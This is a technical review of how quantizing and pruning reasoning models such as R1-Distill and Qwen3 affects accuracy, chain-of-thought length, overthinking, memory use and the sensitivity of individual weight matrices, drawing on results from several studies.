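The distilled models Minitron-Width and R1-Distill-Llama-8B both derive from Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH-500, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 30.2% and Minitron-Width 12.4% in UniComp, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 89.6% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and length limits, but that is unlikely to explain the 77-point gap. R1-Distill-Llama-8B kept all of its weights and learned from a much stronger teacher than Minitron-Width did.

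The R1-Distill scores also depend on the student's size. Students with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 27 to 31 points below R1 on AIME 2024, although DeepSeek trained them on the same solutions as the larger students. The 4-bit student with 32 billion weights and the 16-bit student with 8 billion both take up about 16 GB, but the 4-bit student scored 27 points higher on AIME. For the same memory, distilling into a larger model and then quantizing it worked better than distilling into a smaller one.

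## How quantization changes the length and content of a chain of thought

At 8 bits, quantized reasoning models write chains of thought about as long as the originals, and at 4 bits the chains are usually only slightly longer. At 3 bits and below, small models in particular often write much longer ones. Many of their wrong answers come after the correct answer has appeared in the chain. The extra tokens take time and memory, which offsets part of the saving from quantization.

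### Small errors over thousands of tokens

Rounding slightly changes the probability of every token, and a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens or more, each of which depends on the ones before. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that quantization errors would accumulate over a long chain of thought. In the simplest version of this argument, each token has the same independent probability *e* of ruining the solution, so the chance that *n* tokens contain no such error is

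$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

If a model makes one fatal error per 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token chain succeeds 90% of the time. If quantization raised the rate to one per 10,000, the same chain would succeed only 37% of the time, while a 1,000-token solution would still succeed 90% of the time. This would help explain why quantization lowers scores more on competition problems than on school arithmetic.

However, the formula overestimates the loss of accuracy. QwQ-32B writes about 15,000 tokens per AIME problem. If 4-bit rounding added one fatal error per 10,000 tokens, its score of 76.7% would fall to about 17%. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, it scored 78.9% with 4-bit GPTQ.

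One reason is that tokens are not equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate *k* key tokens, such as facts and logical operators, from the rest:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

By some estimates, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If 900 of 10,000 tokens are key and errors in the others do no harm, an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens gives a 91% chance of success, compared with 37% if an error in any token caused failure. The formula behind this calculation combines other researchers' findings, and nobody has measured all its quantities on one test.

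Errors are also not independent. A wrong number affects every later step that uses it, but the model can recheck its work and correct the number. If it repairs nine out of ten fatal errors, the fatal error rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the chance of success returns to 90%. But repairs take extra tokens, and the model can mistakenly change a step that was right.

### Longer chains at 3 bits

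Lotfi and colleagues measured accuracy and length for four R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B on AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The table gives the changes in average accuracy (in points) and average length (in percent).

| Model | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −2.2, +16% | −3.3, +10% | −19.5, +149% | −10.7, +34% |
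| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.3, +4% | +1.6, +7% | −6.2, +23% | −7.5, +22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.2, +4% | −0.8, −1% | −14.5, +5% | −11.6, +33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −0.3, −2% | +2.0, −4% | −4.0, +14% | −5.3, −3% |
| QwQ-32B | −0.9, +5% | −1.0, +2% | −6.1, +6% | −6.4, +3% |

The most extreme case is the smallest model with 3-bit AWQ. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average chain of thought grew from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With 8-bit weights and activations, the average chain length of the four R1-Distill models changed by no more than 4%.

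Across 28 combinations of model and quantization setting, models that lost more accuracy tended to write more, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between the change in accuracy and the change in length. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning contributes to the loss, but a model that cannot solve a problem may also keep trying for longer, which would produce the same correlation. Extra length also doesn't fully explain the loss, since R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 14.5 points with 3-bit AWQ while writing only 5% more.

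### Right answers that the model abandons

To see what the extra tokens did, the researchers sorted the smallest model's wrong answers on MATH-500 into four types: overthinking, faulty plans, arithmetic mistakes, and formatting or other errors. They defined overthinking as reaching the correct answer somewhere in the chain but not giving it as the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did most of the sorting and agreed with human labels on more than 95% of a sample.

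| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 | Wrong answers | Overthinking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| W4A4 FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% |

One of the problems is to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The full-precision model found the answer, 255, and finished in 1,124 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ model also reached 255, but then wrote several passages beginning with "wait" about what "eight-digit" might mean. After 5,494 tokens it had still not given a final answer.

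Overthinking explains only part of the accuracy loss. If the 3-bit AWQ model had kept every correct answer it reached, it would have scored 74.8%, well below the full-precision model's 85.6%. It made 126 other errors, compared with the full-precision model's 53. With GPTQ, overthinking errors and total errors both doubled, so overthinking's share hardly changed.

The definition of overthinking may also inflate its count for long chains. GPT-5 had to label a chain as overthinking whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, and a model that tries many candidates over 23,000 tokens is more likely to hit the right one by luck.

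### Where the probabilities change most

Lotfi and colleagues then compared the full-precision and 3-bit AWQ models token by token. They gave both models the same text and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. Distillation uses the same measure as its loss, with the teacher in the role that the full-precision model has here. They assigned each value to the token that the quantized model had picked at that position, then averaged the values for each token that appeared at least 50 times.

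The tokens with the highest average divergence included "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "maybe", along with ordinary words such as "so" and "the". Those with the lowest were mostly digits, brackets and other mathematical symbols. The divergence was also much higher where the full-precision model was uncertain. Its rank correlation with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, was 0.92.

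The same rounding error changes token probabilities more when the model is uncertain, as a toy example with two possible tokens shows. Suppose rounding lowers the first token's score by 0.5 relative to the second. If its lead was 0.2, its probability falls from 55% to 43%, and the KL divergence is 0.031. If its lead was 6, its probability falls from 99.8% to 99.6%, and the KL divergence is 0.0004. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the same model runs in different number formats. The outputs diverge mainly where the top two tokens are nearly tied, and reasoning models produce identical outputs less often than instruction-tuned ones.

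Words like "wait" were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at these uncertain positions as at positions where the model was confident, so a small change in the probabilities can start a new line of reasoning. KL divergence does not show whether a token became more or less likely, but the 3-bit model wrote 1.15 high-divergence tokens for each low-divergence token, up from 0.57 at full precision.

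A small average change at digits can still be harmful. In *ReSET*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied R1-Distill models with weights and activations in the 4-bit NVFP4 format, and found damaging errors at digits and operators, where the model is normally confident. In one example, "three" remained the most probable token, but "four" became probable enough for the software to pick it occasionally, and the mistake spread through the rest of the solution. If the chance of error at each digit is 0.1%, a chain with 2,000 digits will contain two such mistakes on average. A method that mainly made the choice of token less random at confident positions raised accuracy by up to about 2 points.

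### Making "wait" and "but" less likely

To test whether hesitation words cause the longer chains, Lotfi and colleagues made them less likely while the model was writing. They chose 50 words, such as "wait", "but", "perhaps" and "recheck", and subtracted a penalty *λ* from their scores *z* at every step *t*:

$$z'_t(v) = z_t(v) - \lambda \quad \text{for each listed token } v.$$

With *λ* = 1, a word's chance of coming next drops from 30% to about 14% if the other scores stay the same. The method needs no training and adds no noticeable computation. The researchers tried eight penalties from 0.5 to 4 and compared the hesitation words with three other lists of 50 tokens. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over six quantization settings and five tests.

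| Penalized tokens | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation words | −12% to −23% | None, or a slight gain |
| Highest KL divergence | Shorter with weak penalties | Loss with strong penalties |
| Random | Almost none | Almost none |
| Lowest KL divergence | Up to +41% | Up to −9.5 points |

Making the hesitation words more likely had the opposite effect, lengthening chains by up to 445% and lowering accuracy by up to 34 points.

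The controls are weaker evidence that the effect is specific to hesitation. The random list contains tokens such as "goalie" and "preseason", which a model would rarely write in a mathematical solution, so penalizing them could not have changed the output much. The list with the lowest divergence includes the marker that ends the chain of thought and the token that ends the whole response. Penalizing those two would lengthen the output even if penalizing mathematical symbols had no effect.

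The penalty helped most where quantization had done the most damage. For the smallest model with 3-bit AWQ, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and the average chain shrank from 23,400 to 12,900 tokens. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, while other errors rose from 126 to 136.

For the larger models, the penalty shortened chains by 4% to 13% in the most aggressive quantization settings, and average accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.2 points. These accuracy figures are probably too favorable, because each comes from the best of eight penalties, chosen on the same tests. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of eight would be about 2 points above average even if the penalty had no effect. The penalty also shortened the full-precision models' chains by 6% to 10%, so it reduces a general tendency of reasoning models to write long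 chains rather than correcting the effects of rounding.

### Why some studies find no extra length

Liu and colleagues report in the abstract of their study's first version that quantized models do not write longer outputs. Their detailed results support this only for mild quantization, meaning 4-bit weights, 8-bit weights and activations, or a 4-bit key-value cache. Outputs grew longer with 3-bit weights, or with weights and activations both at 4 bits, especially for the 1.5-billion-weight model. Harder problems led to longer answers at every precision, but did not cause mildly quantized models to write more than the original. This agrees well with the results of Lotfi and colleagues.

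A low limit on output length cuts off the longest chains and makes the average increase in length look smaller. Liu and colleagues stopped every response at 32,768 tokens. Lotfi and colleagues must have used a higher limit, because the smallest model they tested averaged 38,800 tokens on LiveCodeBench with 3-bit AWQ.

In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond at full precision and with 2-bit GPTQ, using limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The full-precision model's accuracy rose with the limit, but the 2-bit model's accuracy stayed nearly flat while its chains of thought grew much longer. Some 2-bit models began repeating themselves without having reached an answer, while others reached one and kept generating text.

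Stopping these loops recovered much of the accuracy. When software detected repetition, it either used an answer from earlier in the chain or passed the problem to the full-precision model. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, although part of the gain came from the full-precision model. A similar failure can occur when developers round other parts of a model. In *STEPQuant* (2026), a Kimi model with its internal memory state rounded to 4 bits wrote about 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none of the problems.

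*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* reports somewhat longer chains even at 4 bits. Averaged over six reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B's chains were 8% longer with AWQ and 12% longer with GPTQ, while Qwen3-30B's were 14% and 4% longer. Plain round-to-nearest increased length by about 43% in both models. At 3 bits with AWQ, the increase was 33% for the larger model and 276% for the smaller one. The 276% average is high in large part because chains became more than ten times as long on one set of short programming tasks. On AIME they grew by 45%.

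These models always took the most probable token instead of sampling. *ReSET* reports that this makes reasoning models less accurate. Always taking the most probable token may also encourage repetition. On the programming tasks, the 3-bit chains contained more steps, and more of those steps nearly duplicated another step.

Extra reasoning also helps quantized models less than full-precision ones. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning by cutting chains short or adding "wait" when a model was about to stop. Longer chains generally raised accuracy, but by less in quantized models, and very long ones lowered it. They attribute the smaller gain to accumulated rounding errors. Repetition could also explain it, because repeated steps use up tokens without bringing the model closer to an answer.

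### How longer outputs reduce the savings

The time to write an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. If quantization makes each token *s* times as fast but the output grows by a fraction *r*, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{s}{1+r}.$$

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* reports a test in which Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete a set of mixed reasoning tasks at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though common 4-bit software produces tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. With GPTQ, the chains of thought on these tasks were 28% longer, enough to cancel a speedup of that size.

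Larger models can write more extra tokens before quantization stops saving time. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-14B took 137.7 seconds to write 6,000 tokens at 16 bits and 130.1 seconds to write 10,000 at 4 bits. The 4-bit model therefore wrote tokens about 1.8 times as fast, and its chains would have to grow by more than 75% before it became slower than the 16-bit model.

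At 3 bits, small models can lose almost all of the speedup from quantization because their chains of thought get longer. Weights with 3.15 bits each could make generation at most about 5 times as fast. In the MATH-500 example with 3-bit AWQ, the chain was 4.5 times as long, so the model would finish at most about 1.1 times as fast overall, and it solved little more than half as many problems.

On a busy server, longer chains also delay other users. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* simulated this by changing the length of Qwen3-30B's reasoning while the server handled 64 requests at a time. When the chains were 10% longer, the slowest tenth of users waited at least 1,400 seconds for the first visible word instead of 1,050, and the server completed about 15% fewer requests per second.

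Asking a model to be brief is an unreliable fix for long chains because it can lower accuracy. An instruction not to restate earlier reasoning shortened the 4-bit Qwen3-4B's chains by 30% on the programming tasks but lowered accuracy from 90% to 81%. Retraining the model to tolerate rounding also shortened its chains, without this loss of accuracy.

### Dividing memory between weights and reasoning

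Longer chains use more memory as well as more time, because the key-value cache grows with every token. Kim and colleagues studied how to balance model size, bits per weight and length of reasoning within a fixed amount of memory. They tested about 1,700 combinations with Qwen3 models, quantizing the weights with GPTQ. The table gives memory in GB.

| Qwen3 model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 16-bit weights | Cache for 30,000 tokens |
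|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 4B | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 8B | 5.7 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 4.1 |
| 14B | 9.3 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 4.6 |
| 32B | 18.0 | 32.7 | 61.0 | 7.3 |

On AIME 2025, the best use of memory depended on whether the weights took up more or less than about 4.2 GB, the size of the 8-bit model with 4 billion weights (4B). Below that size, a larger model or more bits per weight helped more than longer reasoning. For example, the 4-bit 4B model with 10,000 tokens of reasoning beat the 8-bit 1.7B model with 18,000, although both needed about 3.9 GB. Above 4.2 GB, longer reasoning was the better use of memory until accuracy stopped rising.

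The best number of bits depended on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires more knowledge, large 4-bit models usually gave the best accuracy for the memory they used. On AIME, 8-bit and 16-bit models did better. The 8-bit 8B model beat the 4-bit 14B model, which takes slightly more memory, and the 16-bit 8B model beat the 4-bit 32B model.

This last result conflicts with other studies. Among the R1-Distill models, a 4-bit student with 32 billion weights scored 27 points higher on AIME 2024 than a 16-bit student with 8 billion. Liu and colleagues also found that 3-bit models with 32 billion weights beat a 16-bit model with 7 billion weights and a similar file size by about 17 points on LiveCodeBench.

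Kim and colleagues tested only one quantization method and one model family, and another method might have preserved more accuracy at 4 bits. They also added "wait" whenever a chain of thought ended early, to make the model reason for longer. This could particularly harm quantized models if they are already prone to needless rechecking. Their advice to avoid 4-bit weights for mathematics therefore needs confirmation with other methods.

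Weight quantization saves less memory per user when several users share a model. For a single user with 30,000 tokens of reasoning, quantizing the 4B model from 16 to 4 bits reduces total memory from 11.6 to 6.6 GB. If 16 users share the weights, memory per user falls only from 4.6 to 4.3 GB, because each user still needs a separate cache. Kim and colleagues found that compressing the cache gave a better balance of memory and accuracy at every weight precision. For small models, discarding less useful cache entries worked better than quantizing them all.

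## Why quantization loses less accuracy than pruning

The best-supported explanation is that rounding a weight usually changes it much less than deleting it does. Researchers have also proposed that models need many weights to store facts, and that compressing a few important matrices causes most of the harm. Both ideas have some evidence, but neither explains the gap in reasoning accuracy between quantized and pruned models.

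### How far rounding and pruning move the weights

The weights in a trained model roughly follow a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate the average squared error of each method. If the weights have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, setting all of them to zero gives an error of 1.

If the grid has steps of width Δ, a rounded weight can be off by anything from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, with roughly equal probability. The mean squared error is then

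$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

Weights beyond the ends of the grid add a clipping error. A wider step reduces clipping but increases the rounding error, so there is a best step for each number of bits. For a 4-bit grid, which has 16 values, the best step is about 0.335, and the grid covers weights up to 2.7 standard deviations from zero. Rounding contributes 0.0093 to the error and clipping 0.0022, for a total of about 0.012. For a 3-bit grid, the best step is 0.586 and the total error is 0.037.

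Pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and the error for a removed weight is the weight itself. If pruning removes a share *s* of the weights, namely all those closer to zero than a threshold *t*, the mean squared error is

$$\int_{-t}^{t} w^2\varphi(w)\,dw = s - 2t\,\varphi(t),$$

where *φ* is the height of the bell curve. To remove the smallest half, *t* has to be 0.674. There *φ* is 0.318, so the error is 0.5 − 0.429 = 0.071. Removing three-quarters of the weights leaves an average of 4 bits per weight, as in 4-bit storage. The threshold is then 1.150 and the error is 0.276, more than 20 times that of the 4-bit grid.

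This comparison understates pruning's error because it ignores the space needed to record which weights remain. With a mask that takes one bit per weight, pruning would have to remove 81% of the weights to reach 4 bits per weight, which would raise its error to 0.37. The 2:4 pattern raises the error of 50% pruning from 0.071 to about 0.13.

Real quantization software comes close to the ideal step. In a group of 128 normal weights, the largest is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. A symmetric 4-bit grid that reaches this far has a step of 0.40 and an error of about 0.013.

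If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the squared error of its output is proportional to the squared error of its weights. Taking the square root gives a typical output error of 11% of the output's typical size with the best 4-bit grid, 27% after 50% pruning and 53% after 75% pruning.

Pruning does so badly because it uses bits on precision that the surviving weights don't need. By a standard result in information theory, no method can store normally distributed numbers at *R* bits each with a mean squared error below 4<sup>−*R*</sup>. An ideal method could match the error of 50% pruning with 1.9 bits per weight, but pruning uses an average of 8 because it keeps half the weights at 16 bits. An ideal method would need 3.2 bits per weight to match the error of the 4-bit grid.

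### Tests of the error calculation

*Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) makes the same calculation. It reports signal-to-noise ratios of 19.1 decibels for 4-bit rounding and 5.6 decibels for 75% pruning, which correspond to errors of 0.0123 and 0.275. The 4-bit error is slightly higher than 0.0115, probably because the paper's rounding grid includes zero and so cannot be centered on it.

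Real weights include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. These outliers make the quantization grid coarser but have no effect on the small weights that pruning removes. When Kuzmin and colleagues included outliers in the calculation, quantization still had the smaller error in most cases. Pruning had the smaller error only when outliers were severe and compression was very high, equivalent to 2 or 3 bits per weight, where pruning removes more than 80% of the weights. They found the same pattern in the weights of 46 vision models and three language models with about 3 billion weights each. Giving each small group of weights its own scale should make the cases where pruning does better rarer.

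A better pruning algorithm might still reverse the result, so the researchers also compared the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve with each method. They measured the error in a layer's output rather than in its weights. For pruning, they searched for the exact best choice of which weights to keep and what values to give them. For quantization, they calculated a lower bound on the error and compared it with the error of a solution they had found. At moderate compression, quantization usually had the smaller error regardless of the algorithm, while at 2 or 3 bits the two methods were closer.

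The exact search took up to six weeks of processor time for some layers, so Kuzmin and colleagues ran it on small slices, with 32 to 36 inputs, from about ten layers of four vision models. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B have at least 4,096 inputs, which gives the remaining weights many more ways to compensate for the removed ones. The bounds are therefore not a proof for language models.

They also fine-tuned nine whole models after compression, including one language model, OPT-350m, with 350 million weights. The table compares its perplexity with the errors calculated for normally distributed weights. The bits per weight exclude those needed to store the pruning mask.

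| OPT-350m | Bits per weight | Calculated error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 0 | 14.8 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 0.0001 | 14.8 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 0.012 | 15.3 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0.037 | 15.9 |
| 50% pruned | 8 | 0.071 | 18.0 |
| 56% pruned | 7 | 0.104 | 19.7 |
| 2-bit | 2 | 0.119 | 19.9 |
| 75% pruned | 4 | 0.276 | 35.4 |
| 88% pruned | 2 | 0.498 | 101.4 |

Perplexity rises with the calculated error across the list, even though it mixes the two methods and all the compressed models had further training. The 2-bit model and the one with 56% of its weights pruned have similar errors and almost the same perplexity. This is good evidence that the size of the error matters more than the method that caused it, but it comes from one small model and a test of text prediction. The comparison also used magnitude pruning, which works badly in large language models, so a method such as SparseGPT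 might have narrowed the gap between pruning and quantization.

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, tested the idea on models that were compressed throughout their training. They found that such a model behaves like an uncompressed model with fewer weights:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{(N\rho)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the amount of training data, and *ρ* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each compressed weight is worth. The other letters are constants. Panferov and colleagues could predict *ρ* from the error a storage format introduces in normally distributed numbers, almost as accurately as by measuring it separately for every setting. However, they fitted separate curves for quantization and pruning, so the same error may lead to different losses under the two methods.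 They used only models with 30 to 200 million weights and did not test reasoning.

### GPTQ and SparseGPT as a near-controlled comparison

Comparing GPTQ with SparseGPT is the fairest way to test quantization against pruning on reasoning, because both methods use the same update to correct the remaining weights. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored almost twice as high with 4-bit GPTQ as with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, even though the GPTQ model takes up much less space.

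Von Rad and colleagues also applied SparseGPT and GPTQ to eight reasoning models, and SparseGPT reduced GSM8K accuracy more in every one. Qwen3-0.6B lost 39 points with SparseGPT and 7 with GPTQ, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 4.6 and 0.5. The SparseGPT result for Qwen3-32B looks like a failed run, because accuracy fell from 71.7% to 0.8% while Wanda caused no loss at the same sparsity.

The calculation also predicts that 3-bit rounding will do less harm than 50% pruning, because its error is about half as large. The AIME results for R1-Distill-Llama-70B fit this prediction, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored slightly lower on average across the three tests with 3-bit GPTQ than with 50% AlphaPruning.

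The error in a layer's output is a better guide to accuracy loss than the error in its weights, because weight error doesn't account for the layer's inputs. Weight error alone therefore cannot explain why quantization loses less accuracy than pruning. Among methods that zero half the weights and leave the rest unchanged, magnitude pruning produces the smallest weight error. Yet it damaged LLaMA-7B far more than Wanda did, even though Wanda produces a larger weight error because it tends to keep weights with large inputs.

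Weight error also does little to explain why some models lose more accuracy than others. Removing half the weights should cause about the same error, relative to their size, in any model with normally distributed weights. But after pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B lost about five times as many points on GSM8K as Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody has a formula for predicting the number of wrong answers from errors in individual layers.

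### Whether fewer weights means less knowledge

Zhang and colleagues propose that the number of weights matters more for remembering facts than for reasoning. If so, pruning would harm factual knowledge more than reasoning, while quantization would largely preserve that knowledge because it keeps all the weights.

Their evidence comes from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One question might be where the director of a certain film was born. The researchers tested the models on 100 questions without documents, so the models had to recall every fact from training. They scored answers by exact match with the correct answer and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The table compares these scores, in percent, with accuracy on AIME.

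| Model | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16-bit | 65.6 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| 3-bit GPTAQ | 54.4 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| 50% SparseGPT | 23.3 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| 50% AlphaPruning | 26.7 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 16-bit | 64.4 | 2.7 | 11.0 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the Qwen model reasons about as well as the Llama model but knows much less, and attribute this to its having fewer weights. That is plausible, but Alibaba and Meta also trained the two models on different data, so the comparison does not show how removing weights affects a given model.

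In single runs, raising the Llama model's sparsity from 30% to 40% with SparseGPT reduced its exact-match score on MuSiQue from 14% to 6%, while it solved only two fewer AIME problems. Pruning therefore seemed to damage knowledge before reasoning. But the MuSiQue drop amounts to eight questions, about the size of the 95% margin of error. At 50% sparsity, the model kept similar shares of its original scores, 46% on MuSiQue and 42% on AIME.

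The 3-bit results are a bigger problem for the theory that the number of weights determines how much a model remembers. The 3-bit GPTQ model keeps all its weights, but it scored no better on MuSiQue than the pruned models, which had lost half of theirs. On AIME, it scored at least 20 points higher than they did. If the theory were right, the 3-bit model should have had its clearest advantage on MuSiQue.

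In another experiment, the researchers gave two smaller models the ten most relevant passages for each question. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's F1 score rose from 3.6% to 13.5%, above the 11.0% that the 32-billion-weight version scored without passages. The researchers conclude that going from 32 to 7 billion weights harms memory but does not clearly harm the ability to combine facts. However, they did not give the larger model the passages, so it could still be much better at combining facts. Even with the passages, the smaller model's exact-match score was only 2%, and neither model was made by compressing the other.

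### Recalling a fact and recognizing it

Von Rad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score after Wanda pruning removed half its weights.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. Von Rad and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly from a weak memory or by guessing. For MuSiQue, the model has to produce the answer itself and usually needs several facts. If a pruned model had an independent 70% chance of recalling each fact, it would recall all the facts for a three-fact question only 34% of the time.

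The reasoning tests differ in the opposite direction. GSM8K and MATH-500, which account for most of the reasoning loss in UniComp, require written answers. Two of the three reasoning tests that Zhang and colleagues used, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences, give a fixed set of answers to choose from. In both studies, the ability that looked more robust was the one more often tested with questions that listed the possible answers.

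"Reasoning" also covers different abilities. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement et al., 2023) found that making a model more than 30% smaller considerably reduced its recall of facts from training. Models could lose 60% to 70% of their size and still use information in the prompt, for example to find an answer in a long text or learn a function from examples. The results were similar whether the researchers pruned a model or trained a smaller one from scratch.

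This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim about knowledge, but using information from the prompt is more like solving Temporal Sequences, where the prompt contains the whole timeline, than solving AIME competition problems, which require remembered mathematics and a long chain of correct steps. At 60% sparsity, the pruned R1-Distill models still did well on Temporal Sequences but solved no AIME problems.

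To settle the question, researchers could test the same compressed models on the same facts with and without answer options. They would also need reasoning problems that state every necessary fact and require a written answer, and the models would need to score similarly on both kinds of test before compression. A hundred questions would be too few.

A test of whether the number of weights matters in itself would compare quantized and pruned models with equal output errors. Rounding to 2 bits and pruning about 59% of the weights would be a suitable starting point, since the calculation for normally distributed weights gives them about the same error. If the pruned model then scored lower on factual recall, the missing weights would be the likely cause.

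### Which matrices matter most

Compression could also do more harm in some parts of a model than in others. To find the important parts, Zhang and colleagues studied four behaviors in the chains of thought of R1-Distill models: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. GPT-4o marked the passages that showed each behavior in 120 responses. A person checked samples of ten responses per behavior and found that 78% to 90% of the marks were correct on average.

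For each weight matrix, the researchers averaged the output over the marked passages and subtracted the average over whole responses. The result, *u*, is the direction in which the output shifts when the model shows the behavior. After rescaling *u* to the length of the average output, they calculated the matrix's importance as

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} u^{\top}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a}\right|.$$

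*L*<sub>i</sub> is the model's loss on passage *i*, *a* is the matrix's output, and *n* is the number of responses that show the behavior. The derivative measures how quickly the loss changes as the output changes, so the product estimates how much a shift in the direction *u* would change the loss. If *u* is (0.4, −0.2) and the derivative is (0.5, 0.1), the estimate is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The estimate is reliable only for small changes.

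In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the up projection in the last of the 32 layers had the highest score. An up projection is a matrix in the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It expands each token's 4,096 activations to 14,336. A gate projection of the same size controls how much of each result passes through, and a down projection then reduces the 14,336 activations back to 4,096. The last up projection also stood out in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B before DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's solutions.

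To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues quantized one matrix at a time to 3 bits with round-to-nearest and left the rest of the model at full precision.

| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | Importance | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Layer 32, up | Highest in the model | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Layer 32, gate | Second in its layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
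| Layer 32, value (attention) | Lowest in its layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Layer 31, up | Second among up projections | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Layer 1, up | Lowest among up projections | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Rounding the last up projection, which contains only 0.7% of the model's weights, lowered the average score by 16.3 points. Rounding the first up projection lowered it by 14.7 points, although that matrix had the lowest importance of the 32 up projections. With the first up projection rounded, the model's AIME score fell by 35 points, too much to be chance.

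Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to random variation and report further AIME tests in which the last up projection was more sensitive than the first. With 4-bit rounding, for example, the model scored 20.0% when they rounded the last up projection and 43.3% when they rounded the first. Those results support the importance of the last matrix but do not explain the accuracy lost by rounding the first to 3 bits. An error in the first matrix passes through 31 more layers, and a 3-bit error may be too large for the importance formula.

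These tests also show how harmful round-to-nearest can be. Using it to quantize only the last up-projection matrix to 5 bits gave an AIME score of 26.7%, while quantizing the whole model to 4 bits with AWQ gave 47.8%. The matrix may therefore be very sensitive to round-to-nearest without being a serious weakness in models quantized by better methods.

### Protecting the last layer

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether protecting the important matrices helps. They quantized R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 3 bits with AWQ and restored the three feed-forward matrices in the last layer to 16 bits. These matrices contain about 2% of all weights (2.2% according to the team's conference slides).

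| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 10.0 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 46.0 |
| 3-bit AWQ, last feed-forward block at 16 bits | 16.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 52.6 |

The average rose by 6.57 points, about a third of the drop caused by quantization. All three scores improved, although the gain on AIME equals two of its 30 problems. The change adds about 0.3 bits per weight. The experiment had no control that protected a different 2% of the weights, so some of the gain might come from having more bits anywhere. The test also covered only one model.

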